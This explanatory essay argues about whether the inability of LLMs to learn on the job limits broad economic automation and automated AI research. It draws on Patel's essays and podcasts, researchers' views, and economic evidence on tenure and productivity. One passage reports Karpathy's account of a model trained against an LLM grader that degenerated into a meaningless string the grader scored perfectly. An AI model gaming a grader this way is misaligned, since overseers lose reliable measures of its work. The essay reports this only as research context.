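# Continual learning as a bottleneck on economic automation and on automated AI research

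## The argument that AI cannot replace most workers until it learns on the job

Continual learning means improving from experience over time without losing what was learned before. People do a lot of this at work. A new accountant or video editor, for example, gets better over months by noticing what the client rejects, which shortcuts fail and whom to ask. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire almost all their abilities before customers use them. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others argued that this difference, more than a lack of intelligence, keeps AI from replacing most workers and will continue to until researchers close it.

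### How a model learns, and when it stops

An LLM is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the first stage of building a model, developers run enormous amounts of text through it and adjust the weights to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. Mathematically, training lowers −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, −log p is about 4.6 when p is 1%, about 0.7 when p is 50%, and 0 when p is 100%. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, told Patel in the May 2025 podcast episode *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* that this signal is very dense, since the model gets a correction at every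 token.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come only once, at the end of a long attempt. Sholto Douglas, who worked on scaling up RL at Anthropic, said in the same episode that the score has to track success closely, as it does when a program passes its tests, and that the model has to succeed at least some of the time, or there is no reward to learn from. Software comes with tests, but essays and much office work do not.

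After developers release a model, its weights normally stay fixed. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) notes that commercial assistants overwhelmingly leave the weights frozen for individual users, so corrections from one conversation do not carry over to the next through the model itself. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, documented in research since 1989, in which new training can overwrite the weights that held earlier abilities. Another is that ordinary feedback makes poor training data. Douglas said that a thumbs-up button can be a terrible reward signal, and that he closes some coding suggestions that are 90% right and finishes the work by hand. A training procedure that counted those suggestions as failures would teach the model to avoid mostly correct work.

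During use, a model adapts through its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. Instructions, examples and corrections in the window change what the model produces next without changing its weights, a process researchers call in-context learning. When the session ends, the model loses the text and whatever it learned from it. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) likens this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

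The software around the model, its harness, can reduce the loss by saving notes, files or summaries and putting them back into the context window next time. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in humans and machines, treats such storage as a third kind of memory alongside the weights and the context window. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents on sequences of professional assignments, denotes the weights by θ, the material the harness stores by s, and new experience by e. In general, a learner can use e to update both the weights and the stored material, moving from (θ, s) to (θ′, s′). With frozen weights it can only move from (θ, s) to (θ, s′), so the only changes that survive a session are those the harness saves. All 17 combinations of model and harness in that test, which used the leading models of 2026, had frozen weights.

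### Patel's June 2025 essay

Patel was answering a claim Bricken and Douglas made towards the end of the podcast episode. Bricken told Patel that even if AI progress stalled completely, we should still expect AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years, because they are so valuable and data on them is so easy to collect. He thought this would hold even if developers had to teach the model each task separately. Douglas agreed that existing algorithms would be sufficient, given enough of the right data, and thought the cost would be trivial next to the salaries at stake. When Patel asked what sort of data, Douglas talked about pre-training on every screen in America, which would then allow RL on longer and more realistic goals.

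Patel's reply, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, appeared on 2 June on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a person can do with their mind. Patel began with his own experience of spending probably more than a hundred hours building small LLM tools for the podcast. The tools were meant to rewrite automatic transcripts the way a human editor would, find clips worth posting, and sometimes draft an essay with him passage by passage. LLMs should be at their best on these tasks, which are short, self-contained, and involve only language, but he rated the models five out of ten.

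It bothered him that the models never improved from a five to a six. However often he rewrote the standing instructions, he got nothing close to the improvement he saw in employees. Claude 4 Opus could technically tidy a transcript, but it could not learn his preferences over the months, so he still paid a person to do it. He concluded that people are useful less for raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies as they practise. He also thought large companies had not rebuilt their work around LLMs because it was hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, not because their managers were too stodgy.

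This evidence is thin. It comes from one small media business, the owner gave the mark out of ten, and Patel reports no attempt to train a model on his editors' past work. The case is interesting for the mechanism he proposed, which he explained by comparing it to learning the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. In Patel's alternative, each student gets one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next student, who has to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became, and Patel's point was that users have no other way to teach an LLM.

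The comparison with learning an instrument fits some jobs better than others. Playing one is a physical skill that hardly anyone can put into words, whereas a client's preference for invoices in euros can be written down in one sentence. Patel's essay partly accounts for this. He expected written summaries to be less brittle in software engineering than in most other fields, because so much of a programmer's work is already text, but he had seen them fail there too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, summarises a long session when the context window fills up. Afterwards, it would often undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked hard for, because the reason for it was not in the summary.

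He did not deny that models learn within a session. When he co-wrote an essay with one, its first four paragraphs or so would be bad, but its suggestions would become good after he rewrote those paragraphs and showed it the result. The next session would begin with bad paragraphs again.

Douglas had told Patel that RL on the job itself, using a feedback loop built for the podcast, would make models "incredible" at whatever he wanted, although customers had no way to set one up. Patel answered that his editors had become extremely good without anyone building a bespoke training environment for each part of their work. They noticed small things and thought hard about what the audience liked. He could imagine a smarter model that took general feedback, invented practice problems and trained on them, but this sounded "really hard" to him, and he did not know how well it would carry over to different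 kinds of work.

Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. He gave no calculation for the figure, and it is not a forecast, since he did not expect progress to stop. Losing even a fifth of office jobs would still be an enormous event. Much of his disagreement with the two researchers comes from the difference between tasks and jobs. Bricken spoke of automating tasks, and Patel granted that many of them would be automated, but he denied that a system able to do many of an employee's subtasks passably could replace the employee.

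### Two even-odds dates

Patel ends the essay by forecasting two developments, giving for each a date by which he thought it had a 50% chance of happening.

In his forecast, AI would do his small business's taxes from end to end by 2028, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. This includes finding receipts on different websites, emailing people for missing invoices, filling in the form and sending it to the IRS. Impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027 would not count. He contrasted this with the hopes of Douglas and Bricken, which he summarised as reliable computer use by the end of 2026. In the transcript, the two were more guarded. Douglas was sure that AI could do company expense reports by then, but said that a full tax return depended on whether someone at a lab cared enough to train for it.

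Patel's reasons for choosing 2028 have little to do with continual learning. A model may have to work for two hours before anyone can check the result, which makes each RL attempt slow and expensive. There is no collection of recorded computer use as large as the text on the internet. Ideas that look simple also take time to develop. Two years passed, for example, between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained by RL to reason at length. He thought computer use was at the stage language had reached with GPT-2, four years before GPT-4. A model could meet the terms of this bet without remembering last year's tax return, so the outcome will be better evidence about long computer tasks than about learning on the job.

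His bet for 2032 is the one that tests the argument. He wrote that by then an AI doing any kind of office work would learn from it "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly" as a person does. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand his preferences, the channel and its audience as deeply as a human editor would. He thought seven years was long enough because GPT-1 had been new only seven years earlier, though he saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into the models of the time.

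This standard is demanding, because a system that learned most office jobs at half the human pace would miss it, yet employers might still use that system. The date therefore marks the end of the limit, and partial effects could come well before it. Patel expected a "broken early version" of continual learning to come first, since laboratories have reason to release whatever they have. He also stressed that his uncertainty was wide. The computing power used to train leading models was growing more than fourfold a year, and he thought this growth could not continue past 2030. If the breakthrough had not come by about then, its odds in each later year would drop, and the world might look fairly normal into the 2040s.

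### The argument as premises

Stripped of the podcast and the saxophone, the argument runs as follows.

1. Much of a worker's value consists of things learned after being hired.
2. Current AI models cannot acquire such learning and keep it.
3. Nothing else that the models have can substitute for it.

Therefore AI will not do most paid work across the economy until models can learn on the job.

Premise 2 covers every way a model might retain what it learns from experience, including notes in the harness as well as changes to the weights. It would be false if an assistant improved from month to month by writing itself excellent notes, even if its weights never changed. Premise 3 covers everything other than learning on the job, such as greater general ability or skills that developers trained into the model beforehand.

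The conclusion depends on all three premises. If premise 1 is false, a capable stranger could do most jobs well from a page of instructions, and forgetting everything overnight would be little more than a nuisance. If premise 2 is false, the obstacle is already gone. Premise 3 is easier to overlook. Imagine a firm that marks work out of ten, where a new editor starts at four and reaches eight within six months, while a model stays at five. Over a few years, the editor is well worth having. But if the model scored nine from its first morning, its failure to learn would hardly matter. The conclusion therefore requires that nothing can consistently score nine without knowing the firm, or at least that this will remain true for most jobs. A model that stayed at five would also be a threat at a hundredth of the price, in work where five is good enough.

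Bricken and Douglas disagreed with Patel on this point. They could accept that office workers learn a lot after hiring, and Douglas said there was no evidence that models learn from as few examples as people do. But they bet that a model trained on enough data from enough jobs would already have the skills it needed when it started work. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) took his objection to this strategy further, asking why laboratories would train in skills one by one if a humanlike learner were close.

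The three premises specify what broad automation has to wait for but give no date. Someone who accepts all three may still expect the wait to be short. Predicting a date requires a fourth premise.

4. Models will remain unable to learn on the job until about a given year.

In June 2025, Patel's even-odds estimate for that year was 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, said the essay was basically how he saw things too, but his even-odds estimate was the end of 2028. Douglas had said in May that learning on the job would start to appear within a year or two. Premise 4 also has a different kind of support from the other premises. Researchers can study how workers improve and test what models retain, but predicting when they will solve an open problem relies on judgement and on analogies with earlier breakthroughs.

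Premise 4 is even more important because the argument that made Patel cautious about the next few years also made him expect a very abrupt change once AI could learn on the job. Copies of a model could work in thousands of occupations at once and combine what they learn, which no group of human employees can do. One system would in effect be learning every job in the world, and he thought it might quickly become a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, with no further advance in algorithms.

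### Broad automation and automated AI research

The argument's conclusion is about broad automation, meaning AI that does most paid work across the economy. Automated AI research is narrower, meaning AI that does the work of the people who develop AI models. Taken far enough, it leads to what Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without human help.

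A limit on learning could hold back economic automation without holding back automated AI research, and Patel himself held this view by late 2026. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he repeated that missing learning abilities make models less productive at work. He said GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but "it can't be my video editor". He thought AI research was closer to mathematics than to video editing because so much of it comes with a score. The clearest example is the loss on held-out text, which is the same −log p as in pre-training, measured on documents the model has not seen. A researcher who changes the training method can check whether the loss went down, while a video editor has no such measure of whether a cut will please the boss.

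AI research may be an exception to premise 3. Where results are easy to score, developers can train a skill in advance by RL, which leaves the model less to learn on the job. This preparation is also more economical for AI research, because a laboratory automating its own research has to prepare a model for only one kind of work, in a workplace it knows from the inside. Broad automation would require doing the same for thousands of occupations, in firms that each have their own habits and clients.

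If that is right, premise 4 is also doubtful. Getting models to learn on the job is itself an AI research problem, and automated researchers could work on it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed in a reply to the 2025 essay that full automation of AI research would come before AI matched the best humans at learning on the job. Patel later came to expect a similar order of events, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 by this route.

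Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues for the opposite order, in which AI automates ordinary work before research. According to Epoch AI, researchers need much more than abstract reasoning, because they must also run complex projects over long periods, coordinate with colleagues and operate all kinds of software and equipment. An AI that could do all of this could already do most other jobs. Epoch AI examined 14 tasks of medical scientists and judged that only six needed abstract reasoning alone. Yet several of the other eight involve toxic materials, tissue samples or laboratory instruments, which AI researchers don't handle because their experiments run on computers. The objection does apply to AI researchers' long projects and work with colleagues, where they, like video editors, rely on what they have learned since joining.

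## What continual learning means and what it is confused with

Patel's second premise, that models cannot acquire and retain skills and knowledge on the job, is hard to test because people mean different things by learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an overview from early 2026, equates learning with changes to a model's weights. On that view, an assistant that consults saved notes has not learned, and the premise is true of nearly every commercial product by definition. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* treats continual learning as something a whole system can do, even if the LLM inside it never changes. The second premise uses this wider meaning, because an employer who gets better work each month has little reason to care where the system stores the improvement.

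### The update rule

In full, the update rule from *Continual Learning Exam* reads:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

The subscript n counts learning updates, which need not match days, tasks or conversations. As before, θ stands for the weights, s for what the learner keeps outside them and e for new experience. Experience can include worked examples, records of what the model did and what happened next, scores, and corrections from a client. Uₙ is the procedure that turns the old learner and the new experience into the updated learner on the left-hand side.

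Suppose a client returns an invoice and asks to be billed in euros. The returned invoice and the message are e. If the harness adds "bill this client in euros" to a file, s changes and θ stays the same. If a developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on the corrected invoice, θ changes. A system can also do both. U has a subscript because the procedure can change too. For example, a model that rewrites its own rules for taking notes will learn differently next time. The paper uses the term recursive self-improvement only for lasting changes to the procedure, a looser sense than designing a successor model.

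The rule alone covers any change, including one for the worse, such as a harness deleting half its notes every night. So the definition adds two aims: experience should improve later work, and useful earlier abilities should survive.

It is easy to misjudge whether experience caused an improvement. Suppose an agent does ten bookkeeping jobs for one firm and its score rises from 60 to 75. The same model then does the same jobs with the same tools and feedback, but its saved experience is wiped before each one. If its score still rises from 60 to 70, most of the improvement came from easier jobs or tidier files. The gain from experience is the stateful score minus the stateless one, which is 5 points on the last job, not 15. *Continual Learning Exam* recommends this kind of matched comparison, though its own two trials differ in feedback and second attempts rather than in saved experience.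 Repeating the first job at the end can also show whether the agent has forgotten anything.

### Neighbouring ideas

People often use several other terms to mean continual learning. The table pairs each term with a system that has the named property and as little of the others as possible.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Experience improves later work, and earlier abilities survive | A parcel sorter that engineers retrain every month on thousands of old and new mistakes. It improves for years but fails on any unfamiliar label |
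| Online learning | Predicting, seeing the outcome and adjusting, over and over | A sales forecast that moves a tenth of the way towards each day's takings. After 44 more days, a day has lost 99% of its influence, so last Christmas cannot inform this one |
| Test-time training | Adjusting weights or an adaptive memory on the input at hand | An image classifier that practises on a foggy photograph before labelling it, then restores its old weights |
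| In-context learning | Adapting to text in the context window with fixed weights | An assistant without saved memory that copies a house style from five invoices until the session ends |
| Memory retrieval | Finding stored records and putting them into the context window | A search assistant for a fixed archive of court judgments |
| Sample efficiency | How much a learner improves from each example | A program that works out a straight line from two points, then starts from nothing on the next pair |
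| Generalisation | Doing well on cases unlike those in training | A translation model that handles new subjects after training on billions of words, and never improves again |

Some of these can be part of continual learning. Test-time training computes an update, and it contributes if the system keeps that update. Retrieval contributes if the system also writes new lessons into the store. Patel's 2025 essay used "test time training" and "continual learning" interchangeably, which hides the difference between adapting to one task and being better at the next.

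In-context learning is the easiest to mistake for continual learning, because a model can visibly improve during a session. Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, suggested one reason for this. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, its open model, on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 0.07 bits of weight storage per token. For each token in the context window, the same model holds about 320 kilobytes of working data, some 35 million times as much. His guest, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared what a model knows from training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the context window to working memory. The figures measure only storage, and much of what a model stores may be useless to it.

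Karpathy also gave an example of sample efficiency without generalisation. An LLM can recite a random string of characters after one or two rounds of training on it, which no person could do after one reading. This is very efficient memorisation, but a random string has no pattern that the model could apply to anything else.

### Hard cases

Under the update rule, a system that relies on notes instead of memory can learn from its mistakes. Transformer concludes that it cannot, comparing today's assistants to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on himself because he cannot form new memories. But if Leonard had a job and did better work in his sixth month because of notes he wrote in his first, he and his notes together would have learned. How far he could get in a particular job would depend on whether the job fits into notes and whether he has time to read them each morning,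 but these practical limits don't change the definition.

Having a model reread a whole codebase each morning resembles continual learning, but the model learns the code anew each time and accumulates nothing. *Continual Learning Exam* separates the learner's own state from the state of its surroundings. A record in the firm's software belongs to the surroundings, whereas a summary that the harness saved and loads into the context window belongs to the learner. The codebase is part of the surroundings, so a new copy of the model could read it and do equally well. The distinction blurs if the model writes explanations into the code for its own later use, because the firm and the model then improve as a pair. An employer may be content with that, but the model still lacks any knowledge that never reaches the files, such as why the team abandoned an approach last spring.

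A model can learn continually without learning on the job. If its developer retrains it every week on other people's data but never on yours, its weights change and it may well get better at editing video in general, but it still won't know that your channel's audience hates long introductions. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, described a more ambitious version from *AI 2027*, which he called janky. In it, developers add a training run every week, and later every day, using more and more data from real jobs. Whether that would count as learning *your* job depends on whether the data includes your corrections and whether they still affect the model's behavior after being mixed with everyone else's.

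In the weekly case, people also choose the data and run the training. In an interview with Transformer, Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, set a stricter standard for human-level learning. He said a system must gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and absorb the lesson without overwriting old ones. A firm could still benefit from a system that needs engineers to do all this, but it would have to pay them, whereas Patel's editors improved without help from engineers.

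Finally, a learner that retains everything but needs thousands of examples still fully meets the formal definition. If it needed 3,000 corrected videos to learn an editor's job, a channel making three videos a week would take about 20 years to supply them. A call centre can produce 3,000 calls in a day or two, so the same learner might work well there. Patel's standard of an employee after six months therefore requires learning to be fast, which the formal definition does not, and how hard that requirement is to meet depends on how often the job provides examples to learn from.

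### What Sutton, Karpathy, Sutskever and Patel think is missing

Richard Sutton's complaint is mostly about e, the experience term in the update rule. In *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on RL, told Patel that intelligence comes from acting, seeing what happens and adjusting, whereas LLMs learn from records of what people did. He argued that a system can learn during its normal life only if something in that life shows whether it did the right thing. In his view, an LLM in conversation has no goal to judge its reply against and doesn't change when it gets an unexpected answer. Patel objected that models notice errors and change approach within a session, and that those trained on olympiad problems seem to have the goal of solving them. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to computation, whereas the consequences of actions in the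 world have to be discovered.

His objection applies more to pre-training than to RL, where a grader defines success. It applies again after release, when a client may never say whether a report was any good. He also invoked the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent in advance about the particular people it will work with and what they like. In his view, that knowledge should go directly into the weights. More recently, in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he put LLMs at roughly a quarter of intelligence, a milder judgment than the "dead end" in Patel's title.

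In an October 2025 interview, Karpathy said he wanted a better U. He said that while awake he builds up something like a context window of the day's events, and that during sleep his brain distils some of it into its weights. Models have no such stage. He imagined giving them one, in which a model would review what happened, generate practice material from it and train on that material, perhaps using a small set of extra weights for each user. The obstacle he described is that models' output lacks variety. A model asked to reflect on a book chapter ten times gives nearly the same reflection each time, and a model that trains on too much of its own output gets worse.

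He does not think a very long context window would be enough either. When he was building nanochat, a small and unusual codebase for training a chatbot, coding models kept suggesting the standard tool for synchronising eight graphics chips, though he had written his own routine. He blamed their memory of how such code normally looks. This is one programmer's experience with the models of 2025, but it shows how general knowledge can interfere with learning a particular workplace.

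Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, was more worried about what a learner takes from its experience. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the first student, but to an even greater degree. Evolution might explain why people learn to see or move so easily, but it had no time to prepare them for algebra or programming. Sutskever took people's ability to learn these subjects as a sign that they have a better way of learning. He had ideas about what it was but would not discuss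 them.

An AI video editor with perfect memory could still draw the wrong lesson from a rejected video, because it would have to infer whether the fault lay in the pacing, the music or the opening joke. Sutskever thought people manage this partly because they have a reliable value function, a running sense of how well things are going, which lets a teenager learn to drive in about ten hours without a score at the end of each trip.

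He also questioned the usual picture of AGI as a finished mind that can already do every job. By that standard, he said, a human being is not an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He imagined releasing something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who would then learn to be a programmer or a doctor, rather than training a model for every job beforehand. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

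Patel's employee after six months describes a result that any of these mechanisms could produce. The employee remembers, learns from few examples, and applies the lessons to new work. In later essays, Patel gave more weight to learning from few examples. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he offered sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence and doubted that it had improved much in training, since most progress seemed to come from more and better data. *The next paradigm* explains that sample efficiency matters outside software because nobody can rerun a court case or an election thousands of times in a data centre, and the result may take months to arrive.

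### A gap of degree or of kind

In his reply to the 2025 essay, Ryan Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job is very useful, but did not accept that RL works in a fundamentally different way from human learning. His best guess was that people notice when something went well or badly, because a colleague tells them or they look at the result, and that the brain then makes something like an RL update. He wrote that models could do the same, but less well, because they are weaker at checking their own work and at learning from each update. He considered both weaknesses to be differences of degree and said that models were improving at both, though he gave no measurements.

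He uses "self-checking" to mean judgement that stays accurate even when a model trains to satisfy it. Karpathy described a failure in which a model, trained by RL with an LLM as the grader, suddenly got perfect marks on maths problems. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that the grader happened to score at 100%. Karpathy thought one could train against such a grader for perhaps 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

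Karpathy and Greenblatt disagree about sample efficiency in people as well as machines. Karpathy described RL as "sucking supervision through a straw". Because the score often comes only at the end, training reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including the mistakes. A person would review the solution and decide which parts had worked. Karpathy concluded that people hardly use RL for problem-solving. Greenblatt counts working out what caused a success as part of sample efficiency, so he could describe the same review as a better version of RL. Their dispute is therefore partly about when an improved version of RL should count as a different method.

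*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* argues for a difference in kind. An LLM that learned by imitation can adapt only by choosing among possibilities it can already represent, and the post contends that what a real learner eventually discovers lies far outside that set, however large the context window. If a developer built a system that kept collecting data and updating the weights, the continual learning would come from that training program, not from what the model had learned by imitation. The post leaves open whether such a system could work, and Greenblatt's proposal also updates the weights, so the two views are more compatible than they first appear.

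Some evidence suggests that in-context learning can be more than choosing from a fixed list. Karpathy recalled research in which a network received pairs of numbers lying on a line and had to predict the next one. The researchers found signs that the network was internally running something like a small training procedure. Fitting a line is much simpler than learning a profession, but the result makes it harder to rule out in principle that a frozen model could contain a learning method. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, goes further and expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

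A good test would use a job with invented rules, so that no model could have seen it in training, and count the corrections each model needs to go from 50% to 90% correct decisions. If the count fell from 400 to 200 to 100 over successive generations, the gap would look like one of degree. If newer models started with more correct decisions but needed as many corrections as before for each improvement, Patel would be right to suspect that broader preparation is hiding a lack of progress in learning itself.

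Another useful test would be to keep two systems in the same job for months, one with frozen weights and good notes, the other with regular weight updates. The argument from imitation predicts that the frozen system's gains will level off even with better notes and more context, so continued gains would count against that argument. If only the updated system kept improving, both Greenblatt and the post could be right. To test self-checking, researchers could let a model train on its own verdicts and count the steps before independent reviewers stop agreeing with those verdicts. A rise from 20 steps to 2,000 would favour Greenblatt.

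Even if the gap between how models and people learn is only one of degree, it can be enormous. Greenblatt put the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs of 10²⁷ soon, over 3,000 times as many. If a model with a brain's worth of computation could learn as efficiently as the best people, he argued, a training run of that size would already make it vastly superhuman. So either models learn much less from each example, or matching people takes far more computation per example. For a small business with 150 videos a year, a model that learns a thousand times too slowly is as useless as one that cannot learn at all. The distinction still matters for forecasting, because steady progress can close a gap of degree but not a gap of kind, which requires a new idea.

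An easy first test would use Patel's own podcast. Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning with a little RL would probably fix the tasks Patel complained about, and that nobody had yet made this easy for customers. One could train a model on his editors' past transcripts, before and after editing, and have Patel compare its new work with theirs without knowing which was which. If he could not tell them apart, the problem, at least in this example, would be a missing product. The result would be weaker evidence about jobs that have no archive of corrected work.

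## How much of a worker's value is learned after being hired

Patel's first premise is that much of a worker's value comes from what they learn after being hired. Economists were collecting evidence on this long before LLMs existed. They rely on a distinction Gary Becker drew in the 1960s between general and firm-specific human capital. General human capital means skills that many employers would pay for, such as knowing how to use a spreadsheet. Firm-specific human capital means skills that are valuable to only one employer, such as knowing which of the firm's spreadsheets has the right prices. People acquire both at work, but only their general skills keep their value when they leave.

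The philosopher Michael Polanyi drew attention to tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully put into words. Codified knowledge, by contrast, can be written down in textbooks and manuals. Some firm-specific knowledge is easy to write down, such as a client's preference for invoices in euros, while some tacit knowledge is useful at any studio, such as an editor's sense that a scene has gone on too long. These distinctions matter for AI because a developer could train a general skill into a model before any firm uses it, and a firm could give the model its written rules on the first day. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for knowledge that is both firm-specific and tacit.

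### Wages and tenure

Economists traditionally estimate firm-specific skill from the return to tenure, which is how much more people earn for staying with one employer than they would have earned from the same years of work elsewhere. Topel (1990), in *Specific Capital, Mobility, and Wages*, began with 4,367 American men who had lost a job through a layoff or plant closure and found another. Men who had spent up to five years in the old job earned about 9% less per week in the new one. The loss was about 20% for men who had spent six to ten years in the old job and 36% for those who had spent more than twenty.

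This is what we would expect if long-serving workers had lost knowledge that no other employer would pay for. But good jobs also tend to last, so these men may just have lost unusually well-paid ones. To separate the two explanations, Topel used the pay histories of 1,540 men over 16 years and estimated that ten years in a job raised a typical man's wage by over 25% compared with what he could earn elsewhere.

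Altonji and Williams (2005), in *Do Wages Rise with Job Seniority?*, found a much smaller effect in similar data, about 12% over ten years, and thought even that was probably too high. They traced part of the disagreement to details such as Topel's use of wage and tenure figures from different years. Theodoropoulos and Singleton (2026), in *Returns to Tenure*, compared 47 studies and found ten-year estimates ranging from close to zero to nearly 30%, with many between 0% and 5%. When they applied several standard methods to one set of British payroll records, one method gave a gain of nearly 7% after ten years, while others gave estimates they could not distinguish from zero.

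The effect of tenure on pay is hard to measure because people choose when to change jobs. Able workers may both earn more and leave less often, which would make staying look more valuable than it is. Each year with an employer is also a year of general experience, so economists can separate the effects of tenure and experience only by studying people who changed employers. Some of the skill workers gain may be specific to the industry rather than the firm. Theodoropoulos and Singleton cite research on displaced workers in which those who found work in the same industry kept much of the wage gain from their old tenure, while those who switched industries lost far more.

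A wage return close to zero would count against Patel's premise if pay closely followed what workers produce. It might not for firm-specific skills, because rivals won't bid for knowledge they can't use, so the employer can keep most of the benefit. Theodoropoulos and Singleton therefore warn that low wage returns do not mean that workers learn nothing specific to the firm. Direct measures of output are more informative.

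### How much newcomers improve, and how long it takes

Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, recorded how many each employee installed. Shaw and Lazear (2007), in *Tenure and Output*, followed 1,225 new installers for up to 19 months and found that output was 53% higher after a year than at the start. They compared each worker with their own earlier record, so the increase does not come from weak installers leaving. An installer who never improved would produce about 35% less than one with a year's practice, since 1 − 1/1.53 is about 0.35. Among workers on hourly wages, pay did not rise over the same period.

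In this job, then, a third of a trained worker's output depends on what happens after hiring. Some of that may come from greater effort rather than greater skill. Shaw and Lazear also had no data from other firms, so they couldn't separate learning Safelite's own methods from learning the general craft of fitting windscreens. Most of the craft is presumably the same at a competitor, so the firm-specific share is probably well below 35%. Shaw and Lazear expected learning to take longer in more complicated jobs.

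Caplin, Lee and colleagues (2022) surveyed a much wider range of work in *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience*. They asked managers at 2,747 Danish firms how many years a new employee aged 35 or over, with no relevant experience, would need in the firm's most common occupation before more time in the job brought no substantial gain. About half answered one year, and 38% answered three years or more. The average was 2.9 years in occupations that require a high level of knowledge and 1.5 in unskilled manual work. One year was the shortest answer managers could give for such an employee, so a job that takes three weeks to learn is counted as taking a year.

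The managers also estimated the time for people with experience elsewhere. An experienced newcomer is probably the nearest human equivalent of a well-trained model, because both have plenty of general skill but no knowledge of the firm. Ten or more years of relevant experience cut the average from 2.2 years to 0.7. In jobs that would take a beginner at least five years, the average fell from 5.9 years to 1.1.

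So even veterans need months to learn a new workplace, which supports Patel. But in the most demanding jobs, they have done over 80% of their learning somewhere else, and Bricken and Douglas hope to train this portable skill into a model in advance. The survey is less informative about how much productivity veterans gain in those months, because one who takes a year to become fully productive might start at 95% of full productivity or at 50%. Caplin and colleagues inferred starting productivity from wages and a model of how long employment lasts. They concluded that productivity grows with tenure two to three times as much as wages do.

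### Contractors and maintainers on the same software issues

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports a small side experiment that comes closer to isolating knowledge of one workplace. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, took five recent issues (requests for a repair or change) from one of its own code repositories and split one in two, making six tasks. It recorded how long the repository's maintainers, who look after the code, took on each task. Outside contractors then attempted some of the same tasks. METR's contractors were skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. Maintainers marked the results as they would any proposed change, giving 1 for work they could accept as it stood, 0.75 for work with small blemishes, 0.25 for work that needed changes first and 0 for work that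 needed fundamental revision.

Only four tasks have times for both groups.

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a step that crashed while drawing charts | 5 min | 81 min | 16.2 | 76 min | 1 |
| Change the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| One half of the split issue, slightly altered | 5 min | 69 min | 13.8 | 64 min | 1 |
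| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min | 0.75 |

The contractor's repair of the crash was as good as the maintainer's but took 81 minutes instead of 5. If the repair itself also took the contractor 5 minutes, the other 76 minutes, or 94% of the time, went on things the maintainer didn't need to do. Not all of that was learning about METR's code, because contractors sometimes lacked general knowledge, asking "what is DVC?" (a tool for managing data) or needing a reminder of a common statistical technique. An LLM already knows such things. OpenAI's o1, which had never worked on the repository, scored an average of 0.875 on the crash over six attempts.

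The ratios, which run from about 6 to 19, also make the difference look more dramatic than the extra time does, which is always between 64 and 93 minutes. That extra time seems more like a fixed period of finding one's way around than a delay that grows with the work. If it were fixed at 76 minutes, a contractor would need 556 minutes for a job that takes a maintainer eight hours, only 16% longer. A person would also spend most of that extra time only once, whereas a worker who forgot everything overnight would spend it every day.

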